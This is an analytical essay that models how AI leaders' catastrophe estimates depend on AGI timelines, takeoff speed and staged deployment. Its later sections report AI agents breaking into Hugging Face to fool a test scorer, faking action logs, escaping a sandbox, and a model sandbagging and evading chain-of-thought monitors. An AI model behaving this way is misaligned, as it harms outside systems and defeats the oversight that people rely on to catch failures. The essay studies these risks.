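Expecting AGI sooner can raise someone's estimate of catastrophe because AGI is then more likely to arrive within the period the estimate covers. This effect is small for anyone who already expects AGI soon. An earlier arrival may also change how dangerous AGI is, because people have less time to prepare. That effect could be much larger, but people disagree about whether it increases or reduces the danger, and OpenAI once argued that early AGI would be safer.

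### The chance that AGI arrives

The formula used earlier for Bengio's estimate, the chance that AGI arrives times the conditional risk, works for any period. Suppose a person gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving in the period and catastrophe a 25% chance. Her conditional risk is 25% divided by 90%, or about 28%. If she lowered AGI's chance of arriving to 45%, her estimate of catastrophe would halve to 12.5%. Because she is already 90% sure that AGI will arrive, becoming certain would raise her estimate only to about 28%.

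Suppose a second person also gives AGI a 90% chance but puts the chance of catastrophe at 75%. His conditional risk is about 83%. The table shows the chance of catastrophe each person would give at other probabilities of AGI.

| Chance that AGI arrives | Estimate if the conditional risk is 28% | Estimate if the conditional risk is 83% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 17% |
| 45% | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| 90% | 25% | 75% |
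| 100% | 28% | 83% |

Doubts about AGI's arrival can't explain all of the threefold gap between these two people's estimates as long as both expect AGI soon. Even if the calmer one were only 80% sure of AGI and the more alarmed one were certain, their estimates of the risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives would be 31% and 75%. The difference in confidence would explain a factor of 1.25, and they would still disagree by a factor of 2.4 about how dangerous AGI is.

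The chance of arrival matters much more in a comparison with someone who doubts that AGI will arrive. A sceptic who gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving, and an 85% chance of ending in disaster if it does, would put the overall risk at 17%. That is lower than Amodei's 25%, even though the sceptic thinks AGI itself is far more dangerous.

The 90% is only an illustration, because Amodei didn't give a period or a chance of arrival with his 25%. His forecasts are also conditional. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called powerful AI likely if the scaling laws "continue for only a year or two longer". If he were 90% sure that they would continue and 90% sure that this would be enough, his chance of arrival would be 81%, and a 25% estimate would imply a conditional risk of 31%. A 70% chance of arrival would imply a conditional risk of 36%. Both results are closer to 28% than to 83%.

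AI that falls short of AGI could also do great harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei worried about a successor to the swarm of AI agents that attacked Hugging Face. Within 6–12 months, he wrote, such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The formula then needs another term:

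probability of catastrophe = (chance of AGI × risk with AGI) + (chance of no AGI × risk without it)

Danger from weaker systems makes an estimate depend slightly less on whether AGI arrives. If the risk without AGI were 5%, a person who was 90% sure of AGI and gave an overall estimate of 25% would put the risk with AGI at 27%, almost the same as before. Halving her probability of AGI would lower her overall estimate to 15% instead of 12.5%.

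### How a deadline changes the result

These examples assume a period long enough for AGI to be very likely and for its consequences to follow. A cut-off such as 2030 weakens the result, because people who agree that AGI is close can still disagree about whether it will arrive by then.

Amodei and Hassabis gave different timelines for AGI in January 2026, in a conversation in Davos that the World Economic Forum published. The moderator reminded Amodei that he had predicted a model with the ability of a Nobel laureate in many fields by 2026 or 2027. Amodei didn't think that was far off. He said it could take a few years, but he found it very hard to see how it could take longer. Hassabis kept to his estimate of a 50% chance that a system with all human cognitive abilities would exist by the end of the decade. He argued that AI would automate coding and mathematics sooner than natural science,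 where researchers may have to run an experiment to learn whether an answer is right. He also thought that AI might still lack one or two things, such as the ability to come up with a new hypothesis.

Suppose that one person gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and another gives it 50%, and that both put the risk of catastrophe at 28% if it arrives. The first would then put the chance of a catastrophe from AGI that arrives by 2030 at 25%, and the second at 14%. If the cut-off were 2050 and their chances of arrival were 99% and 95%, their estimates would be 28% and 27%. The later cut-off would shrink the gap between them from 11 percentage points to 1 without either person changing their mind.

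A deadline also limits how much time AGI has to cause harm after it arrives. To allow for this, the calculation has to go year by year:

probability of catastrophe by the deadline = the sum, over every year up to the deadline, of (probability that AGI arrives in that year × probability of catastrophe between then and the deadline)

If the 28% risk is spread evenly over the ten years after AGI arrives, it comes to about 3.2% a year. An arrival at the start of 2028 puts three of those years before the end of 2030, so the risk by then is about 9%. An arrival at the start of 2030 puts only one year before then, so the risk is about 3%. Someone who thought the two dates equally likely would average the two risks and estimate about 6% by the end of 2030. The total risk over the ten years is 28% in both cases, and most of it falls after 2030.

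Altman's 10% limit also runs only to the end of the decade. If the catastrophe in the example were human extinction and AGI arrived at the start of 2028, the risk by the end of the decade would be just within his limit, even though the total risk would be nearly three times as high.

### Have the estimates risen as AGI drew nearer?

If short timelines made the leaders more afraid, their stated risks might have risen as AGI approached. Too few comparable statements exist to tell.

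Amodei is the only one of the six who has given a series of numerical estimates. They rose from 10% or 20% in July 2023 to 25% in September 2025, while his forecast of the wait for powerful AI shrank to a year or two. In January 2026 he gave no new number. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* summarised his view that disaster was plausible but not inevitable. In September 2026 he told CNN that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". Read on their own, these statements suggest a small rise and then perhaps a fall.

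The questions changed, though. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* took the 2025 figure to mean a society-ending disaster. CNN asked whether AI could "kill all humans", as quoted in The Tribune's *Chance that things go wrong*. That is a narrower event, so Amodei could have become more worried since 2025 and still have given a calmer answer. He might also consider 25% "not all that high".

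Old estimates also cause confusion when people repeat them without their dates. On 12 September 2026, the day Amodei published his call for a slowdown, the programmer Armin Ronacher looked up p(doom) on Wikipedia. In *P(doom)*, Ronacher (2026) reported that Amodei's probability of "something bad happening" seemed to be 10–25%. Amodei had given that range three years earlier, but a reader could easily have thought it reflected his view of that summer's events.

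Altman's language became calmer as his timeline shortened, but he was ranking threats in 2015, describing a worst case in 2023 and judging a probability in 2026, so he could have believed all three statements at once. Legg would be the best test of whether estimates change as AGI gets closer, because his predicted date has barely moved while the wait has shrunk from nearly two decades to about two years. But his only well-known estimate of the chance of extinction dates from 2011.

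A better record might not show a rise either, and that would not have to be a mistake. Someone who has expected AGI in 2027 all along learns nothing new about its date when 2026 begins. Her overall estimate should change only when something surprises her. In the example above, the danger in the coming year does grow, from almost nothing long before AGI to about 3% once it has arrived. The Irish Times' *'Humanity needs to wake up' to AI dangers, says Anthropic chief* (2026) quoted a line of Amodei's from January 2026: "We are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023." He may have meant only that this yearly danger had grown.

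By September, however, Amodei reported two surprises. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him. Both seem to be reasons for a higher estimate, but he responded by calling for a slowdown and gave no new figure. His latest percentage therefore dates from a year before the events that changed his mind about the pace of development.

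### Could early AGI be safer?

So far we have treated the conditional risk as the same whenever AGI arrives. Less time to prepare should raise it, but in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), Altman argued for a particular kind of early arrival.

Altman's argument depends on takeoff, the progress from the first AGI to much more powerful successors. AGI could come soon or late, and takeoff could then be slow or fast. *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a discussion on LessWrong, reproduces a passage in which Altman wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest of these four combinations was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". A slow takeoff would give researchers time to work out safety by experiment and society time to adapt. He thought an early start made a slow takeoff more likely, because there would be "less of a compute overhang".

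A compute overhang is a stock of computing power that developers could suddenly use for AGI once they knew how to build it. If they learn how while chips are scarce and expensive, they can run only a limited number of copies, and further progress has to wait for more hardware. If they learn only after many more years of chip-making, the first AGI can spread across a huge number of powerful machines at once. One commenter in the same discussion suggested that after a ten-year delay, AGI might run on a small cluster of computers or even a laptop.

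Another commenter, in a different LessWrong thread, calculated that if the cost of computing halves every two and a half years, it falls by a factor of 256 in twenty years. A project that would cost $7 trillion today would then cost about $27 billion, which a single large company could afford. A ban on AGI research that did not restrict chip-making could therefore end with many groups able to build AGI very quickly.

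Even if this is right, reaching AGI sooner isn't necessarily safer. Hadshar and Lintz, in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, defend a view close to Altman's but point out that it also assumes a slower takeoff adds more safety than is lost by having fewer years before it. If bringing AGI forward by three years made takeoff one year longer, that extra year would have to add more safety than the three lost years would have. They think time is more valuable during takeoff than before it, but how much more is a guess.

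Altman also claimed that short timelines made coordination easier. A LessWrong commenter replied that releasing ChatGPT had sped up the race between companies, which brought AGI closer and made coordination harder. Another noted in OpenAI's favour that the company had described delaying GPT-4 to avoid speeding up the race.

The most damaging objection was based on OpenAI's later conduct. In 2024, *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that Altman was trying to expand the world's supply of AI chips. Commenters put his plan at $7 trillion. If a scarcity of computing power keeps takeoff slow, a company that wants a slow takeoff should not try to end that scarcity. The writer later added in the essay's LessWrong discussion that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in computing deals in 2025.

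Two commenters in that discussion defended Altman. One argued that the danger comes from chips that sit idle or do other work until someone suddenly turns them to AGI. If companies use each new chip for AI as soon as it is made, their systems improve gradually, and developers can learn from failures along the way. The other, who reported working on AI hardware, added that chips made for today's models might be unable to run a very different kind of AI. On this view, a long ban on large training runs would be more dangerous than a building boom, because a group that broke the ban could leap ahead.

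This defence explains why progress up to AGI might be gradual, but it is less convincing about what happens next. A company can move chips from serving chatbot users to AI research within a day. If it owns ten times as many chips when it builds AGI, it can run ten times as many copies. A critic in the discussion offered two thought experiments. If a century of technological progress happened overnight, AGI would come sooner and takeoff would be extremely fast. AGI would come later if everyone on Earth slept for twenty years, but takeoff would be no different. Takeoff speed depends on whether people remove the bottleneck that was holding AGI back, and many who expect AGI from larger versions of today's systems think that bottleneck is chips.

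Some of the disagreement is about the meaning of "overhang". One LessWrong commenter thought very short timelines would leave a larger overhang, because companies could still spend much more on computing when AGI arrived. Altman's argument concerns the computing power that accumulates during a delay. Either kind of overhang could speed up takeoff, so on this account an early AGI would be safer only if the overhang from delay were larger.

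The argument is therefore still a reasonable warning against a long pause that lets chips pile up, but it gives OpenAI little reason to feel safer about AGI arriving soon. Altman expected even a transition that started slowly to happen "pretty quickly in the final stages". He also wanted the most advanced projects to agree at some point to limit the growth of computing power for new models, and to slow down at critical junctures. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compared this to an oil company that carries on as usual while planning to get everything right at some indefinite future time.

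### What an extra year could buy

Amodei's view of delay has changed as the models have improved. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that proposals to pause or slow AI in 2023 had made little sense because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. The models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks, so studying their alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology.

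He argued that by 2026 the models had become capable enough for researchers to learn from them both how to build AI well and how it can go wrong. He now believed that "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided companies used the time to advance alignment (quoted in PBS News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time*, 2026).

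Like the premise that Hadshar and Lintz needed, this argument holds that time is more useful when AI is close to the dangerous level. Amodei uses it to recommend slowing down now, while Altman used his version in 2023 to explain why an early start could be safe. The two positions are compatible if developers start early and then actually slow down as AI approaches the dangerous level.

Amodei's argument about 2023 is stronger for laboratory research than for politics. He also wants extra time for public deliberation, which legislators could have begun in 2023 regardless of what the models could do. He partly answers this in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he writes that before AI's radical effects appeared, even people who wanted to act found it difficult to design the right policies. But if Congress is as slow as he says, an extra year before the danger was visible could still have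 been useful.

To see how much timing could matter, suppose that each added year of preparation cuts the conditional risk by a fifth:

conditional risk after a delay = 28% × 0.8 for each added year

If AGI arrives a year later than assumed, the conditional risk falls from 28% to about 22%, and a second year of delay lowers it to 18%. For someone who still gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving, the two-year delay lowers the overall estimate by nine points, from 25% to 16%. Becoming certain that AGI will arrive, with no delay, would raise her estimate by only three points. By the same rule, if AGI came two years sooner than she had assumed, the conditional risk would be about 44% and her overall estimate 39%.

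The result depends heavily on how much each added year reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. Two added years would bring the risk from 28% to 25% if each year cut it by 5%, but to 7% if each year halved it. Amodei's phrase "greatly reduce" suggests a yearly cut closer to 20% or 50% than to 5%, though he has given no figure.

Anyone who accepts such a rule must accept that short timelines are dangerous. Amodei expects powerful AI within a year or two and thinks another year or two would help greatly, so he can't also think the date hardly matters. Any moderate estimate he gives must already include the added risk of having so little time. Either he thinks AGI would be only moderately dangerous even with little time to prepare, or he expects the industry to get more time.

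Timing still can't explain most of the disagreement between people who expect AGI equally soon. If each year of preparation cuts the risk by a fifth, losing about five years of it would raise the conditional risk from 28% to 83%. But two people who give the same date for AGI expect the same number of years to prepare. They may disagree about how much safety work researchers and companies will do in that time.

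Delay may also do harm. Amodei warns that going too slowly could put the wrong people in charge. Suppose a two-year delay reduced the conditional risk to 18% for careful developers but gave a careless rival, whose AGI carried a 60% risk, a 20% chance of reaching AGI first. The overall risk, given AGI, would be about 26%, and the delay would lose almost all its benefit. If the rival's chance of getting there first rose to about 24%, the delay would not reduce the overall risk at all.

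The laboratories' delays have so far been much shorter than two years. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Amodei's announcement on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. If that delayed powerful AI everywhere by six weeks, a 28% risk would fall to a little over 27% under the rule. If rivals kept going, Anthropic's delay might not postpone powerful AI at all.

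Anthropic's success may have used up some of the time Amodei now wants. He hopes that a leading company with good safety practices will push its rivals to copy them, but he admits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "being ahead also accelerates the field". If Anthropic has brought powerful AI forward by a year, then by the rule above, its good influence would have to cut the risk by a fifth to offset that.

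## Does releasing AI in steps lower the risk?

A person who expects AGI within a year or two can still give a moderate estimate of catastrophe if she thinks developers can release AI in steps and learn from each model how to make the next one safer. OpenAI calls this approach iterative deployment. It protects against catastrophe only if the failures people see early have something in common with those that could be fatal later.

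### How iterative deployment works

OpenAI used to think of AGI as a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explained in March 2025 that people who expect such a moment can only practice for it, so they treat weak systems with far more caution than those systems seem to need. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, an early text generator that it at first withheld because it feared malicious uses. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, the best way to prepare for the next system is to learn from the current one, and OpenAI concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

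Each round begins with OpenAI testing a model for dangerous capabilities before release. Once the model is out, people use it in ways no tester thought of, and some misuse it. OpenAI studies what goes wrong and changes the model, its safeguards and its tests. Meanwhile, the public learns what AI can now do. OpenAI had earlier written that society "must have time to update and adjust" to increasingly capable AI. OpenAI then applies the lessons to the next model and repeats the process.

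A step can stop short of a public release. OpenAI says that if a model's risks become unacceptable, it may test the model only in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release tools the model has made without releasing the model itself. It concedes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, criticised the document soon after it appeared, arguing that it subtly biases the company towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thought the document was strong given its assumptions, but he strongly disagreed with several of them.

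Releasing AI in steps lowers the risk of catastrophe only under at least four assumptions. Capability has to grow without large jumps, or experience with the current model will reveal little about the next. Failures have to become visible, and the early ones have to be survivable. Corrections also have to fix the cause of a failure, because hiding only the symptom leaves a more capable successor with the same flaw.

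### How small risks add up

Suppose developers build ten more generations of AI, and each carries the same chance of an irrecoverable failure, one that nobody can put right afterwards. The chance of at least one such failure is:

total risk = 1 − (1 − risk per generation)¹⁰

| Risk in each generation | Total over ten generations |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 10% |
| 2.8% | about 25% |
| 7% | about 52% |

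Someone who accepts Amodei's figure of 25% for the total risk of catastrophe could therefore believe that each generation is about 97% safe. She would only have to lower that estimate to 93% for the total risk to rise above 50%. Nobody can measure the safety of an untested model anywhere near precisely enough to distinguish 97% from 93%.

Releasing AI in smaller steps lowers the total risk only if people learn from each step and make changes before the next. Smaller steps alone don't lower it, because twenty generations with a 1.4% risk each also come to about 25%.

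No AI model has yet caused an irrecoverable failure, but that is weak evidence of safety, and even weaker if the danger comes late. Suppose the risk is 0.1% in each of the first five of ten generations, because those models are too weak to escape human control, and 5% in each of the last five. The total risk is then about 23%. If the risk stayed at 0.1% throughout, the total would be about 1%. In both cases, the first five generations have a 99.5% chance of passing without disaster, so getting through them safely wouldn't show which case is true.

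Corrections could make a large difference, though. If companies used the lessons of the first five generations to halve the risk in each of the last five, from 5% to 2.5%, the total would fall from 23% to about 12%. We should therefore judge iterative deployment mainly by what companies do after small failures, because the absence of large ones is much weaker evidence.

### Does capability grow without large jumps?

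Google DeepMind has set out this assumption in the most detail. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), who include Legg, call it "approximate continuity". They assume that AI's general capabilities will not jump by a large amount when inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. They think that if AI went in one step from chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, developers would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem. If progress is continuous, developers can prepare for the capabilities that the next few increases in scale might bring, and prepare for more powerful systems later.

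The assumption allows for some surprises. A model may improve suddenly, as long as it doesn't jump from being completely unable to do a task to doing it reliably. Surprises must also be rare enough for a company to deal with each at reasonable expense, and confined to narrow skills, so that a system's weaknesses elsewhere limit what it can do with the new skill. Shah and colleagues value iterative deployment partly because a company's users are collectively likely to discover a capability that the company missed.

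Their evidence comes mostly from tests that average scores over many tasks. One study they cite forecast these averages across a tenfold increase in computing power, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Another predicted a model's average error rate on 17 tasks to within one point, using a twentieth of that model's computing power. They report that performance on a single task almost never jumps from chance to above 90% in one increase of scale.

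This is good evidence that average ability grows fairly smoothly, but the danger may depend on a particular skill. A 20-point error could be the difference between a model that usually fails to break out of a test environment and one that often succeeds.

A bigger difficulty is that continuous progress could still be very fast. Shah and colleagues assume that progress is continuous relative to its inputs, but they assume nothing about how long it takes. They find it plausible that AI will automate much of AI research, which would make research effort grow very fast. Capability could then pass through several stages in a few months without breaking the assumption, because each stage would still follow from a matching increase in effort. This worry is not only theoretical, since Amodei reports that AI sped up its own development in the summer of 2026.

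Shah and colleagues answer that AI would also have to take over more of the safety work, so that it speeds up along with everything else. OpenAI has already moved in this direction. Its newest large model, Astra, was the first whose training it supervised with significant help from other models, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). This could preserve the laboratory's part of iterative deployment. It does much less for the part that depends on society, because faster experiments don't help a legislature deliberate faster. It also adds a way to miss failures, since a supervising model may share the blind spots of the model it supervises.

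### An update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could endanger people's mental health. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April and restored an earlier version.

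ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In that post, the company promised to refine its core training techniques and let more users try out changes. Iterative deployment worked much as OpenAI says it should in this case. The failure was visible in ordinary conversations, OpenAI could reverse it within days, and the company changed its methods as well as the model.

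The case is less reassuring about the value of foresight. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) he was concerned that the company had trained and deployed a model whose goals differed so clearly from the ones the company wanted. He pointed out that OpenAI's own specification for its models' behaviour had an entire section against sycophancy. OpenAI had anticipated this failure and still released the model to a huge audience.

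Reversal was also easy because the model ran on OpenAI's computers. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can't recall the copies. Withdrawing a model also wouldn't get rid of a pathogen that someone had already made with its help. Shah and colleagues don't apply trial and error to harms that severe, because people can't wait for them to happen before deciding how to prevent them.

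### The attack on Hugging Face

The best evidence about more dangerous failures comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards to find out what its models could do, and kept each agent in a sandbox that should have cut it off from the internet and the other agents.

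METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sent three investigators to OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had tasks that were impossible as set. About 700 of the 1,200 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The scorer didn't make the check they were trying to get around, and the attack didn't improve their scores.

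The agents did real but limited damage. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's systems and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

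There were signs of trouble well before the attack. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided to let the evaluation continue. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI's security team began repairing the affected system, and the tests then resumed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the people leading the repair did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

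The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruders had reached its data (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, nearly eight weeks after its staff had first seen agents break the rules.

Better monitoring might have stopped the breach. OpenAI already had software that reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but did not run it on these tests. The company calculates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. However, OpenAI improved its monitoring using the investigation's findings, so this result is weaker evidence of how well the software would catch unfamiliar failures.

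The attack also exposes a gap in the continuity assumption. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Even if each agent was only slightly more capable than its predecessors, a tester who measured them one at a time would have underestimated what hundreds could do together.

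In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during pre-release tests, Axios reports. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's disclosure, on 30 July, concerned three organisations and misconfigured tests going back to April. This damage was also survivable, but other companies could not learn from some of it until months later. If each laboratory studies only its own failures, the same mistake can happen at several of them, and the damage has to be survivable each time.

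### Did the corrections reach the cause?

OpenAI traced part of the agents' behaviour to training. During one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings, and sometimes earned rewards for it. One agent that had to recreate a piece of software broke into the original, copied it and received a high score. Stronger sandboxes alone would have left that incentive in place.

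The company therefore changed its training to reward models that recognise a broken or impossible task and then ask for help or stop. The new training also teaches models to distrust instructions from agents without the authority to give them. These changes address a plausible cause, which quickly withdrawing a product cannot do.

There is only limited evidence that they work. OpenAI built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks in which models could attack the surrounding security systems. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the older public model, tried to do so in 56% of trials without its usual safeguards, and that Astra never did. But the test was modelled on one failure, so it can't show how Astra would behave in a different one. Sol is also an imperfect comparison, because an unreleased model did most of the damage in July. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt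 (2026) puts Sol's share of the activity at roughly 5%.

Nobody outside OpenAI has checked these corrections in full. The three investigators studied what the agents did and why, but their agreement with the company excluded its safeguards and planned remedies. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations that also assess whether a developer's countermeasures address the root causes. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

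### Failures that happen before release

None of these lessons came from a public release. The model behind most of the attack was for internal research only, so it had no public users whose experience could have warned OpenAI. Iterative deployment is meant to let people encounter each new capability in a weaker form first. In July, Hugging Face instead encountered a new capability when it was attacked by a system it had no reason to know existed.

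Public use might not have revealed the danger anyway. After the attack, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during the test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standard software and instructions. This is good for customers, but it means their feedback concerns only a much safer version of the model than the one the laboratory tests.

Outside rules have a similar gap for unreleased models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applies the company's process for assessing catastrophic risks to externally deployed models, but only "in some cases" to internal ones. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the unreleased model that did most of the work in the breach.

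OpenAI replies that a lab can also stage access internally. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on its own for very long periods, which OpenAI first gave to a limited number of its staff. During one task, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to a workplace chat service, but the benchmark's instructions asked for a public submission. Where earlier models had given up, this one spent about an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to submit the results publicly.

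OpenAI paused access and turned the failures it had seen into new tests. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so it trained this one to remember them better. It also built a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions, because each action can look harmless by itself. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion in the following weeks.

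This is a fair example of iterative deployment inside a laboratory. People saw a failure in use that their tests had missed, found a likely cause, and checked the correction before widening access. One weakness is that a laboratory can't count on taking back what a model has sent outside. OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but other participants had already copied the method in it. No harm came of this, because the method was only a better way to train a small language model.

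The other weakness of releasing in steps is that it can miss risks during testing and training. OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the same day it connected the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. It had protected the everyday internal use of one model while cybersecurity tests of another ran without comparable monitoring. The message boards had begun earlier, during training in May, before there was a finished model to give to staff. At that stage a laboratory can't start with a smaller group of users, because there are no users yet, so it can only restrict what the system can reach.

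OpenAI has since extended its controls to that stage. It now monitors the chain of thought whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning, the part of training that rewards successful behaviour. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. New models of Astra's class must pass an alignment check before anyone at the company uses them. OpenAI also paused some training and would have to do so again whenever the checks failed.

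### Astra's staged release

GPT-6 Astra was the first model released under these stricter rules. It was also the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. With the right tools, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

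OpenAI staged Astra's release by who could use it and by what it would do for them. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI gave Astra to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak programme for cybersecurity. Paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were to follow within days. Fortune (2026) reports that only a handful of partners would get the most advanced cybersecurity functions, and that OpenAI planned to extend these later to more people who defend computer systems.

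Restricting the dangerous functions is more useful than giving the first organisations access a few days before the general public. The restrictions give defenders a chance to repair their systems before attackers have the same help, and OpenAI can keep them in place for as long as it likes. A delay of a few days can expose an obvious fault such as GPT-4o's flattery, but it is too short to reveal a failure that builds up slowly. The agents' message boards, for example, had been in use for about two months before they led to the attack.

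Even this short delay frustrated users, and Altman apologised and promised wider access soon, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. Fortune reports that OpenAI also regards sales of AI for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue. User demand and revenue therefore both give OpenAI reasons to shorten the steps, but the safety argument is stronger when the steps are long enough for people to learn something.

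### Warning or near miss?

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", and the evidence partly supports this. The damage was limited, and the company published what it found and changed its training and security. If a similar failure had first appeared in a much more capable system, the results could have been far worse.

But the agents were also trying to get a better score, a fairly harmless goal, and Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. In more than 7% of the transcripts the investigators studied, agents had faked records of their actions, though only in small, easily noticed trials meant for the automatic scorer. Agents with the same skills and a reason to hide from their developers might have left much less evidence.

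OpenAI also had a warning before the attack. Its staff had seen agents break out in May, and the company kept the tests running. An early failure makes later models safer only if somebody acts on it, so I think the July 2026 attack is evidence that such failures can be survivable, but stronger evidence against relying on laboratories to catch them in time.

For equally dangerous models, the total risk depends heavily on how many failures the laboratory stops. Suppose each of the ten generations has a 10% chance of producing a failure that would become irrecoverable if nobody stopped it. A laboratory that stops 90% of such failures leaves a 1% risk per generation, or about 10% across all ten. If it stops 72% of them, the total is about 25%, and if it stops only 30%, about 52%.

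That vigilance may become harder to maintain. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra behaves better than GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's tests but is harder to monitor. It has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to write down anything incriminating there. When testers told it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides coded reasoning in ordinary text, and most of these results come from tests where people told the model to evade monitoring. Even so, the software that OpenAI says would have caught the July attack a day early relies on models writing down what they are doing.

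## Can alignment be worked out by experiment on existing models?

Even if a lab catches every failure in time, it still has to know how to fix them. The lab leaders' second premise is that researchers can learn how by experimenting on existing models, before any model is powerful enough to escape control. Someone who accepts this premise can expect AGI soon and still think it will probably be aligned.

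### Three scenarios

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) argues that the range of possible AI systems, failures and remedies is too large to explore by theory alone. Researchers who rely on theory may focus on problems that never arise and miss large ones that do. Experiments on small models aren't enough either, because some dangers may appear only in systems near human level and some remedies work only on large models. This was Anthropic's reason for building highly capable systems itself, though it admitted that this kind of safety research might speed up the release of dangerous technology.

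Anthropic described three scenarios for how hard alignment might be, without claiming to know which was right. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are largely sufficient, and the main dangers are misuse and social disruption. Those techniques include reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers people prefer, and Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a written set of principles. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, people can't control a system broadly more capable than themselves, so nobody should build one.

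Experiments reduce the danger mostly in the intermediate scenario. To see by how much, we can split the conditional risk from misalignment, leaving out misuse:

risk from misalignment = the sum, over the three scenarios, of (chance of the scenario × risk in it)

Anthropic gave no probabilities, so the numbers below are only an illustration.

| Scenario | Chance | Risk if experiments teach little | Risk if experiments work well |
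|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 40% | 1% | 1% |
| Intermediate | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Pessimistic | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Overall | | about 36% | about 20% |

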